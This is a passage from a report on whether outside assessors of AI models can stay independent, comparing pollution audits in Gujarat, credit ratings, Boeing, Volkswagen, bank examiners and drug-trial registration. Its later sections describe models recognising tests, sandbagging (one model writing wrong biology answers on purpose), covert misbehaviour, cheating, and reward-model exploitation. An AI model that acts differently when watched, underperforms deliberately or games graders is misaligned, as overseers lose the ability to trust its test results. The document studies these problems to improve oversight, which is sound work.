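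1. **Random assignment.** The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. **Central payment.** A common pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
3. **Backchecks.** Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
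4. **Pay for accuracy, in the second year only.** The half of the auditors whose readings best matched the backchecks earned 52,500 rupees per audit. The next quarter earned 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at some control plants, which tested whether auditors under the old system reported truthfully. Auditors had reported that 7% of control plants exceeded the legal limit for particles in boiler smoke, but the colleges found that 59% did. Suspiciously many of the auditors' readings, 73%, fell between three quarters of the limit and the limit itself, compared with 19% of the colleges' readings.

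Across all pollutants, auditors in the control group falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit, while auditors under the new system did so for about 5%. Some cheating continued, since 39% of the particle readings under the new system fell just below the limit, compared with 14% in the backchecks.

Nine audit firms worked under both systems at the same time in the first year, and 15 did in the second. Duflo and colleagues found that a given firm's readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at plants under the new system than at plants under the old one. The improvement therefore did not come from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

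Plants in the treatment group also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than the control group's. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero. The dirtiest plants made nearly all the cuts, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them. The share of readings within the limits hardly changed.

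The estimate for emissions is less certain than the one for false reporting. A few control plants had extremely high readings, and capping the top 1% of readings reduces the effect to 0.11 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues think the extreme readings are real, because those plants had a record of breaking the rules.

### Which part of the package worked

Every plant in the treatment group had randomly assigned auditors, central payment and backchecks together, so the experiment does not show how much each contributed. The researchers considered their sample too small to test the parts separately. The Gujarat experiment therefore does not prove that it would work to have AI companies pay into a common fund but keep choosing their own assessors.

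Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts of the reform depend on one another. If a plant can still choose its auditor, auditors benefit from a reputation for leniency, even with backchecks. If a central fund pays more but nobody checks the work, an auditor can keep the extra money and invent the readings as before. Random assignment also achieves little if the fee is too low to cover the measurements.

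The evidence on two of the parts is weaker. When auditors began to be paid for accuracy, reported pollution in the treatment group rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the control group, after falling through the previous year. Another change at the same time might explain the rise, but only if it affected the treatment plants alone.

Duflo and colleagues also found what they call tentative evidence that checking auditors' work improves their reporting even when plants choose and pay them. In the control group, auditors reported more accurately after a recent backcheck at one of their client plants.

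Reputation had some value in Gujarat too. In related work, the same researchers found some evidence that auditors known for accuracy could charge more. But enough plants wanted a cheap, favourable report to keep the less accurate auditors in business.

The experiment lasted only two years, and the researchers acknowledge that the colleges might eventually have begun to collude with the auditors. It also did nothing about plants that filed no audit report, roughly 30% in both groups. The researchers tentatively estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of about $7,300, but this depends on strong assumptions about the damage pollution does.

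### Ratings and inspections in finance

Finance offers evidence from a much larger market, although nobody assigned the auditors or rating agencies at random. Before the 2008 crisis, banks shopped around for ratings and paid the agencies for them, and many of those ratings turned out to be far too high. This alone does not prove the fees were to blame, because an honest agency could also have misjudged the housing market.

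Two studies that Duflo and colleagues summarise help to separate these explanations. Griffin and Tang (2011) studied one rating agency's assessments of collateralised debt obligations (bundles of debt sold to investors in slices). The agency's internal surveillance team judged these products more accurately than its more business-oriented ratings team, and the gap between their assessments predicted later downgrades. So at least some people at the agency were capable of more accurate ratings. But the surveillance team may have had newer information or better tools, in which case commercial pressure would explain only part of the gap.

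Strobl and Xia (2011) compared the ratings that two agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors, gave the same companies. The ratings differed more where the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake. A simple difference in method between the agencies would not produce that pattern by itself. But companies that bring in a lot of business may also be unusual in other ways that make them harder to rate, so this evidence is only suggestive.

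After Enron, the US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. The board decides who may audit listed companies, investigates and sets fines. Companies still hire and pay their own auditors, but the act restricted the other services that auditors could sell to them. Three former chairmen of the US securities regulator wanted to require companies to change auditors periodically, but Congress did not adopt the idea.

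It is hard to tell how much public inspection improved audits just by comparing the years before and after 2002, because the same Act also introduced the restrictions on other services, which might explain any improvement. Auditors may also have become more careful because they had watched Andersen collapse. The backchecks in Gujarat's control group give some independent reason to think that inspection helps.

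But inspectors have to use their powers. Gujarat's regulator could have taken away a dishonest auditor's certificate, yet its staff considered the reports so unreliable that they reviewed them mostly as a formality. Penalties can also be too small to matter. Scholl points to the accountants of FTX, the failed cryptocurrency exchange, who were fined only $745,000.

### Four ways to pay for an AI assessment

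In each of the following arrangements, the assessor may still have a reason to please someone.

| Source of money | Who usually chooses the assessor | Example or proposal | Pressure that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Company fee** | The company | Accenture at Anthropic | Fear of losing the client |
| **Pooled levy** | The fund | Koivula and Tlaie's plan | The companies' influence over the fund |
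| **Government contract** | The government | Experts whom the European Commission appoints to test models | Politics and public budgets |
| **Philanthropy** | The company and the assessor, by agreement | METR at Anthropic and OpenAI | Fear of losing access; dependence on donors |

Audit funding is quickest to arrange when the company pays the auditor itself. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that staff from Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, would work inside the company to test safeguards and assess whether its models behave in line with human values. According to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), Anthropic decided to pay for this directly because the work was urgent, but thinks the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources.

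Accenture also has a separate deal with Anthropic to promote Anthropic's AI tools to businesses. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reported that the press releases announcing the assessment did not address this possible conflict. There is no evidence that Accenture has softened any finding, but like Andersen with Enron, it has more to lose than the assessment fee if it upsets its client.

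According to Stan Ventures, OpenAI pays some assessors and subsidises computing for others, and says it never ties payment to a favourable result. This rule prevents a company from paying extra for a favourable result, but the company can still hire a different assessor the next year if it dislikes the result.

A pooled levy comes closest to what worked in Gujarat. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that each leading AI company pay 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI into a shared fund. In July 2025, they expected this to raise between $10 million and $50 million from each of the top companies, about what a large listed company pays for its financial audit. An independent non-profit would run the fund, choose and pay the assessors, and move them to a different company after a set period.

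Their plan omits random assignment and backchecks, two of the parts that Duflo and colleagues think central payment depends on. The plan would have the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, start the fund. Companies would contribute voluntarily, so one that disliked a report could threaten to stop paying. A legal duty to contribute would remove that threat. Jefferson Public Radio reports that Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, wants governments to pay into the fund as well.

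Under a government contract, the assessor depends on the government rather than the company for money, but a government that wants its AI industry to grow may not want to hear bad news about it either. A regulator could reduce this risk by committing to fund assessments for several years at a time and by letting assessors publish without its approval.

METR relies on philanthropy instead of company fees, and it took no payment from OpenAI for its review of the Hugging Face attack. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) also states that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. Both facts make the review more credible. However, Koivula and Tlaie consider philanthropy too unpredictable and too small to support the whole field.

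### Access can work like a fee

An assessor that turns down a company's money still needs the company's permission to see its models. In a disclosure that NPR quotes, METR said that its work with unreleased models and its free use of AI products encourage "a cordial relationship with AI companies". It also said that it shares a research centre with some AI company employees, and that some people on the project in question had close personal relationships with company staff. Changing who pays would do little about such relationships in a field so small that people with the right skills have often worked together.

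Companies also decide how much time an assessor gets. SecureBio agreed with OpenAI on five working days to test Astra before its release, reduced the scope of its assessment to fit, and then received only four. An independent evaluation often needs at least 20, according to the AEF-1 standard. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the non-profit AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power".

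Evaluators' fear that companies won't let them back in is credible, but it does not show how much they leave out of their reports. METR has continued to publish findings unfavourable to Anthropic, including criticism of the company's report on automated research, and Anthropic later gave it more access. But METR is well known and has its own donors, so it may be able to publish such criticism more safely than a small firm that depends on a few clients.

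In September 2026 more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter calling for standards to protect assessors' independence. The signatories included a former OpenAI whistleblower and the head of the United Nations' scientific panel on AI. According to Jefferson Public Radio, they urged leading AI companies to:

- use evaluators who keep full editorial control over their work;
- use evaluators who disclose their conflicts of interest in a meaningful way and reduce them;
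- give access to several evaluation groups, all at the level of the company's own safety staff.

The letter's request for several groups would probably help most. If three assessors see the same evidence, a lenient one risks embarrassment when the other two publish, and the company gains less by shutting out a single critic. But the company would still choose all three, and could pick ones it expected to be lenient. Some of the letter's signatories would also benefit from more demand for evaluation, though this is a weak reason to reject proposals that would put them under closer scrutiny.

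### Why a smokestack is easier to check

The colleges in Gujarat measured the same pollutants at the same places as the auditors, used the same methods, and compared the results with a legal limit. If an auditor reported 140 and the college found 300, the auditor's figure needed an explanation.

A second team could repeat some of the tests behind a decision like Anthropic's on Mythos 5 and the CB-2 threshold, but the decision depends on how much weight to give each piece of evidence. If the two teams disagreed, either might be right.

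Gujarat's pay for accuracy would be particularly hard to copy in AI assessments. Gujarat could reward auditors for matching the backcheck because the backcheck was close to the truth. If an AI assessor earned a bonus for agreeing with a second team's overall judgement, it would have a reason to guess what that team would say. A bonus could work for the parts of an assessment that somebody can repeat, such as test scores or checks on whether the company kept the records it claimed to.

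Leniency may also take a different form in AI than in Gujarat, where auditors seem to have invented readings. An assessor of AI models could help its client without writing anything false, by putting less effort into drawing out a dangerous ability, accepting a narrower question or choosing a milder word in the summary. These choices are harder to detect than an invented number, so it is less certain that the Gujarat reforms would work for AI. But that difficulty also gives assessors more room to be lenient, so it is a poor reason to trust the present arrangement.

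Qualified auditors are also scarcer in AI than they were in Gujarat, where any certified firm could sample a textile plant's waste water. Only a few organisations can assess a model's ability to help with biological weapons, and they need time to learn how a company works. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year in complex settings. A regulator could assign an AI assessor at random from a short list of qualified ones and keep it in place for two or three years.

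### An experiment with AI assessors

A regulator or a pooled fund could test whether company choice biases AI assessments. Over several years, it could assign assessors at random for half the reviews and let companies choose their own for the rest. In both halves, a second team would review the same evidence and reach its own conclusion before seeing the first team's.

The two teams would sometimes disagree only because the questions were hard, and the first team would then be stricter than the second about as often as it was more lenient. If the first team tended to be more lenient when the company had chosen it, but not when the fund had, that would be good evidence of bias.

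The main difficulty is sample size. Even 473 plants were too few to test each of Gujarat's reforms separately, and only a handful of companies build the most advanced models. The researchers would have to compare individual findings within each review, such as whether the company tried hard enough to draw out a particular ability, and allow for findings from the same review being related. They should also use the same assessors in both halves where they can, as happened with some of Gujarat's audit firms, so that a difference in skill is not mistaken for a difference in honesty.

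## Whether outsiders can detect what a company or a model conceals

An honest assessor can still miss a serious problem if the company leaves it out of the file or the model behaves well during the test. People who favour outside assessment think enough access largely solves this. They can point to a pilot in the summer of 2026, when METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine the system OpenAI uses to monitor its agents. In three weeks the two found several new weaknesses, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, although they had not verified the fixes OpenAI says it made.

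Sceptics can reply that OpenAI had invited the outsiders to look for those weaknesses. After the White House accord, Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* pointed out that a company with something to hide would still have considerable control over what outsiders see and which risks they investigate. The model may also mislead an assessor if it recognises the test. Boeing kept information about the 737 MAX from its regulator, and Volkswagen's diesel cars passed emissions tests using software that detected when they were being tested.

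### What Boeing did not tell its regulator

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, approved the first 737 MAX in March 2017. Two 737 MAXs crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. In both crashes a faulty sensor triggered MCAS, software that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one.

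Boeing had done part of the certification work itself. Under a programme that Congress mandated, the FAA lets manufacturers' employees do some of this work on its behalf. Critics quoted by Good Morning America said this created a conflict of interest. In 2019 an international panel of aviation authorities, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, concluded that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to assess independently how Boeing planned to certify it.

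In Boeing's own simulator, a company test pilot took more than 10 seconds to diagnose and respond to an unwanted MCAS activation, while federal guidelines assume that pilots respond within four. According to Business Jet Traveler, congressional investigators found that Boeing had kept this result from the FAA and its customers, and that no rule required the company to disclose it. Boeing also failed to disclose that a standard alert, meant to warn pilots when the two sensors disagreed, did not work on about 80% of the fleet.

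CBS News' *House panel blasts Boeing and FAA over fatal 737 Max crashes* reported that several engineers and test pilots had expressed concerns about MCAS that Boeing never resolved. An outsider who interviewed them privately might have learned more than one who read the certification file. This supports the critics of OpenAI's November agreements, who objected most to the limits on talking to employees.

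But a better-informed FAA might still have approved the 737 MAX. Its managers had overruled their own technical experts "at the behest of Boeing", according to Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020).

Most of these findings come from the House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic staff wrote it, and its broadest judgement, that the industry had captured the FAA, is more open to dispute than the simulator result. The investigators had 18 months and an estimated 600,000 pages of records, and they knew from two crashes which system to study, whereas a reviewer in 2016 would have had to single out MCAS from all the aircraft's systems.

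Both Boeing and the FAA suggested that the certification had complied with the rules. If they were right, reviewers checking only for compliance would have passed the aircraft, and only reviewers checking for adequacy could have questioned whether one sensor and a four-second response were good enough.

Congress changed the rules in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about any system that can act on critical flight controls without a command from the pilots, and how it can fail. The FAA must approve the company employees who do work on its behalf, and the company may not interfere with them. The Act also protects employees who report safety problems.

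It is hard to tell how well the reform has worked. A panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight in January 2024, but the cause was missing bolts, a manufacturing fault rather than a certification one. The duty to disclose still seems worth copying. Illinois will require AI companies to give auditors whatever the audit reasonably needs, but auditors cannot ask for the results of an alarming test they don't know about. An explicit duty to hand over unfavourable results would help.

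### How road tests exposed Volkswagen

Outsiders were able to discover that Volkswagen's cars were dirty without information from the company. In 2013 researchers at West Virginia University tested three diesel cars for the International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group. They measured the exhaust during ordinary driving with portable instruments fitted to the cars.

Two Volkswagens met the US limit for nitrogen oxides in the laboratory, but on the road one emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and the other 5 to 20 times. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed at or below the limit even on the road, so ordinary driving alone could not explain the Volkswagens' excess.

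Volkswagen had installed software that recognised the official emissions test and ran the emission controls fully only during it. The test was easy to recognise because it followed a fixed, published procedure. The researchers published their results in 2014, which showed only that something was wrong. Volkswagen offered technical explanations and a recall, but California's regulator retested the cars and found that they still exceeded the limit. The company admitted the deception in September 2015, after regulators made clear that they would not approve its next models without an explanation. The US Environmental Protection Agency put emissions at up to 40 times the limit, and about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

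The road test succeeded because Volkswagen had not prepared for it, and because nitrogen oxide emissions measured on a motorway can be compared directly with those measured in a laboratory. Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026), in *Scaling Laws*, discuss the equivalent difficulty in AI as the "Volkswagen problem". Detecting cheating is harder in AI because outsiders can buy access to a released model but cannot see what it does for other customers, and they cannot buy access at all to models that a company uses only internally. Another difference is that a model may learn to recognise tests without anyone at the company wanting it to, whereas Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote the software that cheated.

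### Inspectors who choose where to look

Anthropic compares its embedded assessors to bank examiners, and economists have studied whether closer attention from examiners changes what banks do. Simply comparing closely supervised banks with lightly supervised ones would make supervision look harmful, because supervisors spend the most time on the banks that worry them.

Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, in *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (2020), avoided this problem by comparing similar banks in different Federal Reserve districts. Supervisors spend extra hours on the largest few banks in each district, so a bank near the top in one district may get more attention than a bank of the same size that ranks lower in another. The banks that got the extra attention had less risky loans and less volatile results than similar banks, yet they grew as fast and were as profitable.

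Kandrac and Schlusche, in *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* (2021), studied a sudden loss of supervision. In 1983 the regulator of American savings institutions moved an office from Little Rock to Dallas. Much of the office's supervisory staff left, and it carried out fewer examinations. The institutions it oversaw then took more risks and failed more often than comparable institutions elsewhere.

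Both studies suggest that examiners make banks more careful, but they do not show that examiners uncover what banks conceal. *The Real Effects of Bank Supervision* (2021), by Passalacqua, Angelini and colleagues, offers more direct evidence from Italy, where banks were selected partly at random for on-site inspection. Inspected banks became more likely to reclassify loans as bad, which suggests that they had been under-reporting their losses.

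Ratings also depend on who does the examining. Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues compared federal and state examiners who took turns at the same American banks on a fixed timetable, in *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014). The federal examiners downgraded the banks' ratings almost twice as often. An embedded assessor with full access could therefore see a problem and still rate it mildly.

*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) describes a second experiment in Gujarat, which tested whether more inspections help and who should choose the targets. The researchers worked with the environmental regulator to double the inspection rate at a randomly chosen group of plants. The extra visits were also assigned at random, so the regulator's staff could not direct them at the plants they suspected.

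In an earlier version of the study, from 2014, plants in the treatment group were more than twice as likely as the others to be inspected and cited for breaking pollution standards, but they complied only slightly more often. The random visits seldom reached the extreme polluters, for whom the regulator reserved its costly penalties. The average inspection in the treatment group cost a plant about half as much as one in the control group.

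When the regulator chose which plants to inspect, half got less than one inspection a year, while those it expected to be dirtiest might get ten. Duflo and colleagues estimated that these targeted inspections cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. The estimate comes from simulations with an economic model, so it is less certain than the weak effect of random visits, which the experiment measured directly. They also found that the regulator had poor information about pollution and that better monitoring would reduce emissions further.

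For AI, this is a reason to let assessors follow their suspicions instead of only drawing random samples. An assessor who notices an odd result in one training run should be able to spend the next month investigating it. Random checks are still useful because a company that can predict an assessor's suspicions can hide problems where the assessor won't look. Random backchecks also exposed Gujarat's dishonest auditors. A sensible assessor would choose most checks by judgement and some at random.

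### Models that recognise a test

A model may be able to change its behaviour as soon as it notices that it is being tested, so short-notice inspections may work less well on models than on factories, which cannot clean up in time.

*Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) warned that evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, was a worsening problem. It put the rate at 1–2% for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 20.6% for experimental models trained by reinforcement learning. Such rates are now common or low. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) studied six OpenAI models, which mentioned being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The tests differ, so the figures do not measure a trend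 precisely.

A model may recognise a test without mentioning it, so in *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well models can tell evaluations from real use. They showed 12 models 746 transcripts, a mix of both, and asked which were which. On a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means the model always rates a test as more test-like than a real conversation, the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest model from each of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI scored higher than its predecessors.

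Even this measurement depends on the choice of questions, as some scores fell by up to 0.08 when every model got the same questions instead of the ones that suited it best. The newest models Li and colleagues tested, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, have also since been replaced. In a passage quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI says that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra.

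A model's recognising a test matters for a threshold decision only if it changes the result, and the evidence on that is mixed. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers edited the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3. The rate of covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2% to 24.2% when they removed passages about being tested, and fell from 24.5% to 18.6% when they inserted such passages. A test of the unedited model would have made it look safer than it was.

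Hsu and Arnesen found the opposite when they compared a safety test with similar situations in anonymised records of real use, roughly as the road tests did for cars. The test measured whether a model heeds a warning it encounters during a programming task. All six models did worse in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points.

What a model thought the test was for seems to explain the result. Models that guessed correctly respected the warning 61.3% of the time. Those that thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions did so only 22.8% of the time, presumably because they took the warning for a trick. In another experiment, telling models that they were being tested made no significant difference, but telling them the right purpose and telling them a wrong one moved the results substantially in opposite directions. Hsu and Arnesen caution that they could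 match tests with real situations only approximately. OpenAI was also studying its own models, using records that no outsider has.

A small trial of Anthropic's Fable 5.2 fits this explanation. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put the model in an environment that tempted it to cheat, and it cheated in 34% of runs. When peralice added a sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. Fable 5.1's rate barely changed, from 57% to 53%. The sentence also hinted at what the benchmark measured, so Fable 5.2 may have responded to that hint rather than to being told it was a test. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative.

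Knecht and colleagues, however, found that reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not the models said they were being tested, according to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026).

An assessor cannot correct for evaluation awareness by adding a fixed margin to every score, because the error may raise or lower a score. Evaluation awareness also affects tests of dangerous knowledge, which are central to decisions on biological weapons. In one of Apollo's 2025 tests, the instructions implied that a model would lose abilities if it did too well. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned being evaluated in 33% of runs, and in one of them it deliberately wrote several wrong biology answers before deciding to give the right ones, according to eWeek's *AI Caught ‘Scheming’ on Ethics Test*.

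Companies don't always publish what an outsider would need to judge how much test awareness distorts a model's results. For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic reported that internal signs of test awareness were connected to one of the model's choices in 43% of its audit transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the system card gives little or no idea whether those choices made the model look better or worse, or by how much.

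*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a third party declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model so often mentioned being tested that the results were unreliable. Declining was more honest than reporting a clean result, but it left the public without an independent judgement of the model.

### What access to the inside of a model adds

Apollo Research proposes outside reviews of training runs in *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026). It also wants outsiders to have access to a model's internals. It argues that outsiders who can only question a finished model and read its answers will soon struggle to support any strong claim about deception. Apollo would do some of this work itself, so it benefits if others accept the argument. The table shows what each kind of access could add.

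| Access | What the assessor might learn | What could still go unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| **Finished model only** | How it behaves in the assessor's own tests | Whether it recognised them |
| **Raw written reasoning** | Whether it mentions a test or a plan to mislead | Anything it does not write down |
| **Internal activations** (the numbers a model computes while producing an answer) | Signs of recognition that never reach the text | Signs that current methods cannot read |
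| **Means to edit reasoning or activations** | Whether behaviour changes when the model stops treating the situation as a test | Whether the editing itself caused the change |
| **Earlier checkpoints** (versions saved during training) | Tendencies that later training hid | Tendencies that were hidden throughout |
| **Training data and rewards** | Whether training rewarded bad behaviour | Combined effects of many small incentives |
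| **Records of the developer's decisions** | How the developer responded to warning signs | Changes that nobody recorded |

The case is strongest for examining a model's activations. Anthropic examined the internals of Mythos Preview and found signs of test awareness that the model had not mentioned in 6.5% of cases, compared with 0.8% in which the model had mentioned it. Someone reading only the model's reasoning would have missed most of these cases. In both Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6, some kinds of misbehaviour increased when Anthropic suppressed the internal signals associated with being tested. An outsider could not have run either check without Anthropic's help.

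Methods for detecting what a model conceals are still imperfect. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* reports that, for all six models studied, simple detectors could use a model's activations to tell test prompts from ordinary ones. But this does not prove that the models act on the difference.

Earlier checkpoints and training records can also help an assessor tell whether training removed a problem or only hid it. Suppose a developer notices a model reasoning about how to please its grader, and adds training examples with better-looking reasoning until the problem seems to go away. Each correction may be sensible, but after many of them the model may have stopped the bad reasoning or only stopped showing it, and the finished model would look the same either way. An assessor could compare the checkpoints from before and after each correction, and check the training records for what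 the developer was trying to fix.

Training records also cover a model's behaviour before it is finished. Apollo Research argues that testing the final version could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development.

However, Apollo concedes that a model that hid its intentions throughout training would escape this kind of review too. It also says that nobody has yet seen a model develop stable, hidden goals of its own in ordinary training, so it isn't clear how to test for one even with perfect access. An assessor with all the access in the table could reasonably report finding no sign of scheming, but could not yet say how likely they were to find it if it were there.

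### Planting problems for assessors to find

A direct way to measure how likely assessors are to find a concealed problem is to plant one, ask them to look for it, and count how often they succeed. Researchers have tried this on a small scale with models.

Anthropic published one such trial, *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, in March 2025. Its researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden aim, exploiting known flaws in the systems that score models during training. They then gave the model to four teams who did not know the aim. The three teams that found it had the model's weights and training data, while the team that failed could only use the model in the ordinary way.

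This is encouraging for supporters of deeper access, but four teams are too few to show how much difference the access made. The teams also knew there was something to find. Searching the training data works well only if the company hands over all of it, which a company that wanted to hide the problem would not do.

The UK AI Security Institute and its collaborators ran a later, harder trial, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025). One group prepared five models, some of which deliberately underperformed on tests in ways meant to be hard to detect. A second group studied the models' behaviour, examined their internals and trained them further, but could not reliably tell which ones were underperforming. Further training consistently brought out the hidden abilities, but it sometimes improved the other models too, so an assessor who relied on it would have raised false alarms.

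The two results are compatible. Anthropic's teams were looking for a fault that nobody had worked hard to hide from them, while the institute's teams faced people who knew the detection methods. The institute's exercise is closer to the case of a company or model trying to deceive an assessor, and a threshold decision on biological weapons depends on tests that a model could fail on purpose. For those tests, further training seems the better safeguard for now, despite its false alarms, because it can at least reveal the ability that the threshold concerns.

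Both trials concerned models, and neither tested whether an assessor can catch a company that withholds a bad test result, as Boeing did with its simulator result. A trial of this would be easier to arrange. A regulator could take the complete file on an old threshold decision, delete some unfavourable runs or alter a memo, and give different versions to different teams. Some teams should get the unaltered file, to check whether assessors report deception where there is none.

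The regulator could also vary access at random, giving some teams only documents, others documents and staff interviews, and others the original logs. Each file can contain several planted problems, and many teams can examine the same file, so the small number of AI companies would limit this experiment less than it would limit a comparison of real audits. Someone other than the company and the assessors should choose the problems and keep the answers secret.

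Such trials would provide measured detection rates for the assurance levels that Brundage and colleagues propose. Suppose teams working at AAL-2 found nine out of ten careless omissions but only two out of ten deliberate deletions. Auditors could then publish those rates with their opinions, and a legislature could decide whether catching two in ten deliberate deletions was good enough for a model that might help someone make a weapon.

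## Whether standard reports and submitted data reveal more of the truth

A company can leave an unfavourable test out of its report because outsiders rarely know which tests it ran. Supporters of common formats and compulsory filings expect them to expose such gaps, along with weak evidence. Sceptics expect longer documents that reveal little more, like the compliance framework in which OpenAI repeated the EU code's terms. Few AI reporting duties have existed long enough to show who is right. But medicine and pollution control have had similar duties for decades, and researchers have compared companies' reports with better records of what happened.

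### What the drug regulator knew

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a company may sell a new medicine. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) compared the FDA's files on 12 antidepressants, which covered 74 trials with 12,564 patients, with the journal articles that doctors could read. To someone who read only the journals, 94% of the trials would have appeared positive, meaning that the drug clearly beat a placebo on the trial's main measure. The FDA had judged only 51% of them positive.

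| FDA's judgement | Published as positive | Published as not positive | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Positive (38 trials)** | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| **Negative or questionable (36 trials)** | 11 | 3 | 22 |

Some of the published trials were also misreported. In 11 trials the drug failed on the planned main measure, but the article presented a more favourable result as the main one. Nine of those articles omitted the planned measure. Overall, the drugs did work better than placebo, but they looked 32% more effective in the journals than in the FDA's files, with an average benefit of 0.41 standard deviations instead of 0.31.

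The FDA could see the difference because of four rules:

1. A company must register with the FDA every trial that it intends to use in support of an application.
2. The plan for each trial must state beforehand exactly how the company will collect and analyse the data.
3. The company must report the results obtained by those methods.
4. It must also submit the raw data, so that the FDA's statisticians can run their own analyses.

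The register reveals missing trials, the plan reveals a switched outcome measure, and the raw data reveal errors in the analysis. A doctor who had only the journal article could not check for any of these problems.

Turner and colleagues could not tell whether companies had held back the unpublished trials or journals had rejected them. That uncertainty matters less for AI, where companies publish their own model reports and journals cannot be responsible for omissions. *Reporting bias in medical research* lists examples from 40 medical conditions, so the problem extends beyond antidepressants.

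But the FDA's knowledge did not automatically reach doctors. For the eight older drugs, Turner and colleagues relied on paper copies that other researchers had obtained under freedom-of-information law. Such requests can also return incomplete data. *Initial Severity and Antidepressant Benefits* used a request for everything the FDA could release on six antidepressants, but the documents lacked the average change in patients' symptoms for nine trials that had failed to show a significant benefit. Likewise, an AI regulator with complete evaluation data might make better decisions while customers and other governments continued to rely on the company's account. To prevent that reliance, the regulator would have to publish its own findings.

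### Heart trials before and after public registration

ClinicalTrials.gov, a public registry where researchers declare a trial's main measure, opened in 2000. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large trials of drugs and food supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the main measure. Of the 25 published in 2000 or later, only 2 (8%) did. Researchers registered all the later trials before publishing the results, but none of the earlier ones.

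Registration could plausibly have this effect because a heart trial measures many outcomes, and some will look favourable by chance. Researchers who have not declared their main measure can choose it after seeing the results. In 12 of the 25 later trials, the treatment showed a significant benefit on a cardiovascular measure other than the main one. Kaplan and Irvin suggest that if researchers had been free to emphasise those results, the later trials might have looked about as successful as the earlier ones.

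Kaplan and Irvin do not claim that registration caused the fall. The sample was small, and other things changed around 2000. Ordinary heart care improved, which made it harder for a new treatment to add anything, and the institute became more involved in designing and running the trials. They could rule out a change in the comparison treatment as the main cause, because the share of trials using a placebo rose only from 60% to 64%.

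Their list shows that 18 of the 25 later trials had started before 2000, so the researchers could not have used the public registry at the outset. If registration helped in those trials, it did so by limiting what researchers could claim at the end. The study is therefore weaker evidence than the antidepressant one, which compared two accounts of the same trials. Still, in the 12 trials with other favourable results, researchers would have had room to headline one of those instead.

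### When nobody collects the fines

A 2007 US law required public reporting for many clinical trials. Researchers must register a trial within 21 days of enrolling the first patient and report summary results within 12 months of its main completion date, according to *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities*.

Companies that needed the FDA's approval complied with the law very well. *Registration, results reporting, and publication bias of clinical trials supporting FDA approval* compares trials of approved neurological and psychiatric drugs from before and after the law. The share of trials on the registry rose from 64% to 100%, and the share with results on the registry rose from 10% to 100%. Before the law, 17 of 29 trials without a positive result were either unpublished or published with a misleading interpretation. Afterwards, there were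 only six trials without a positive result, and this was true of one of them.

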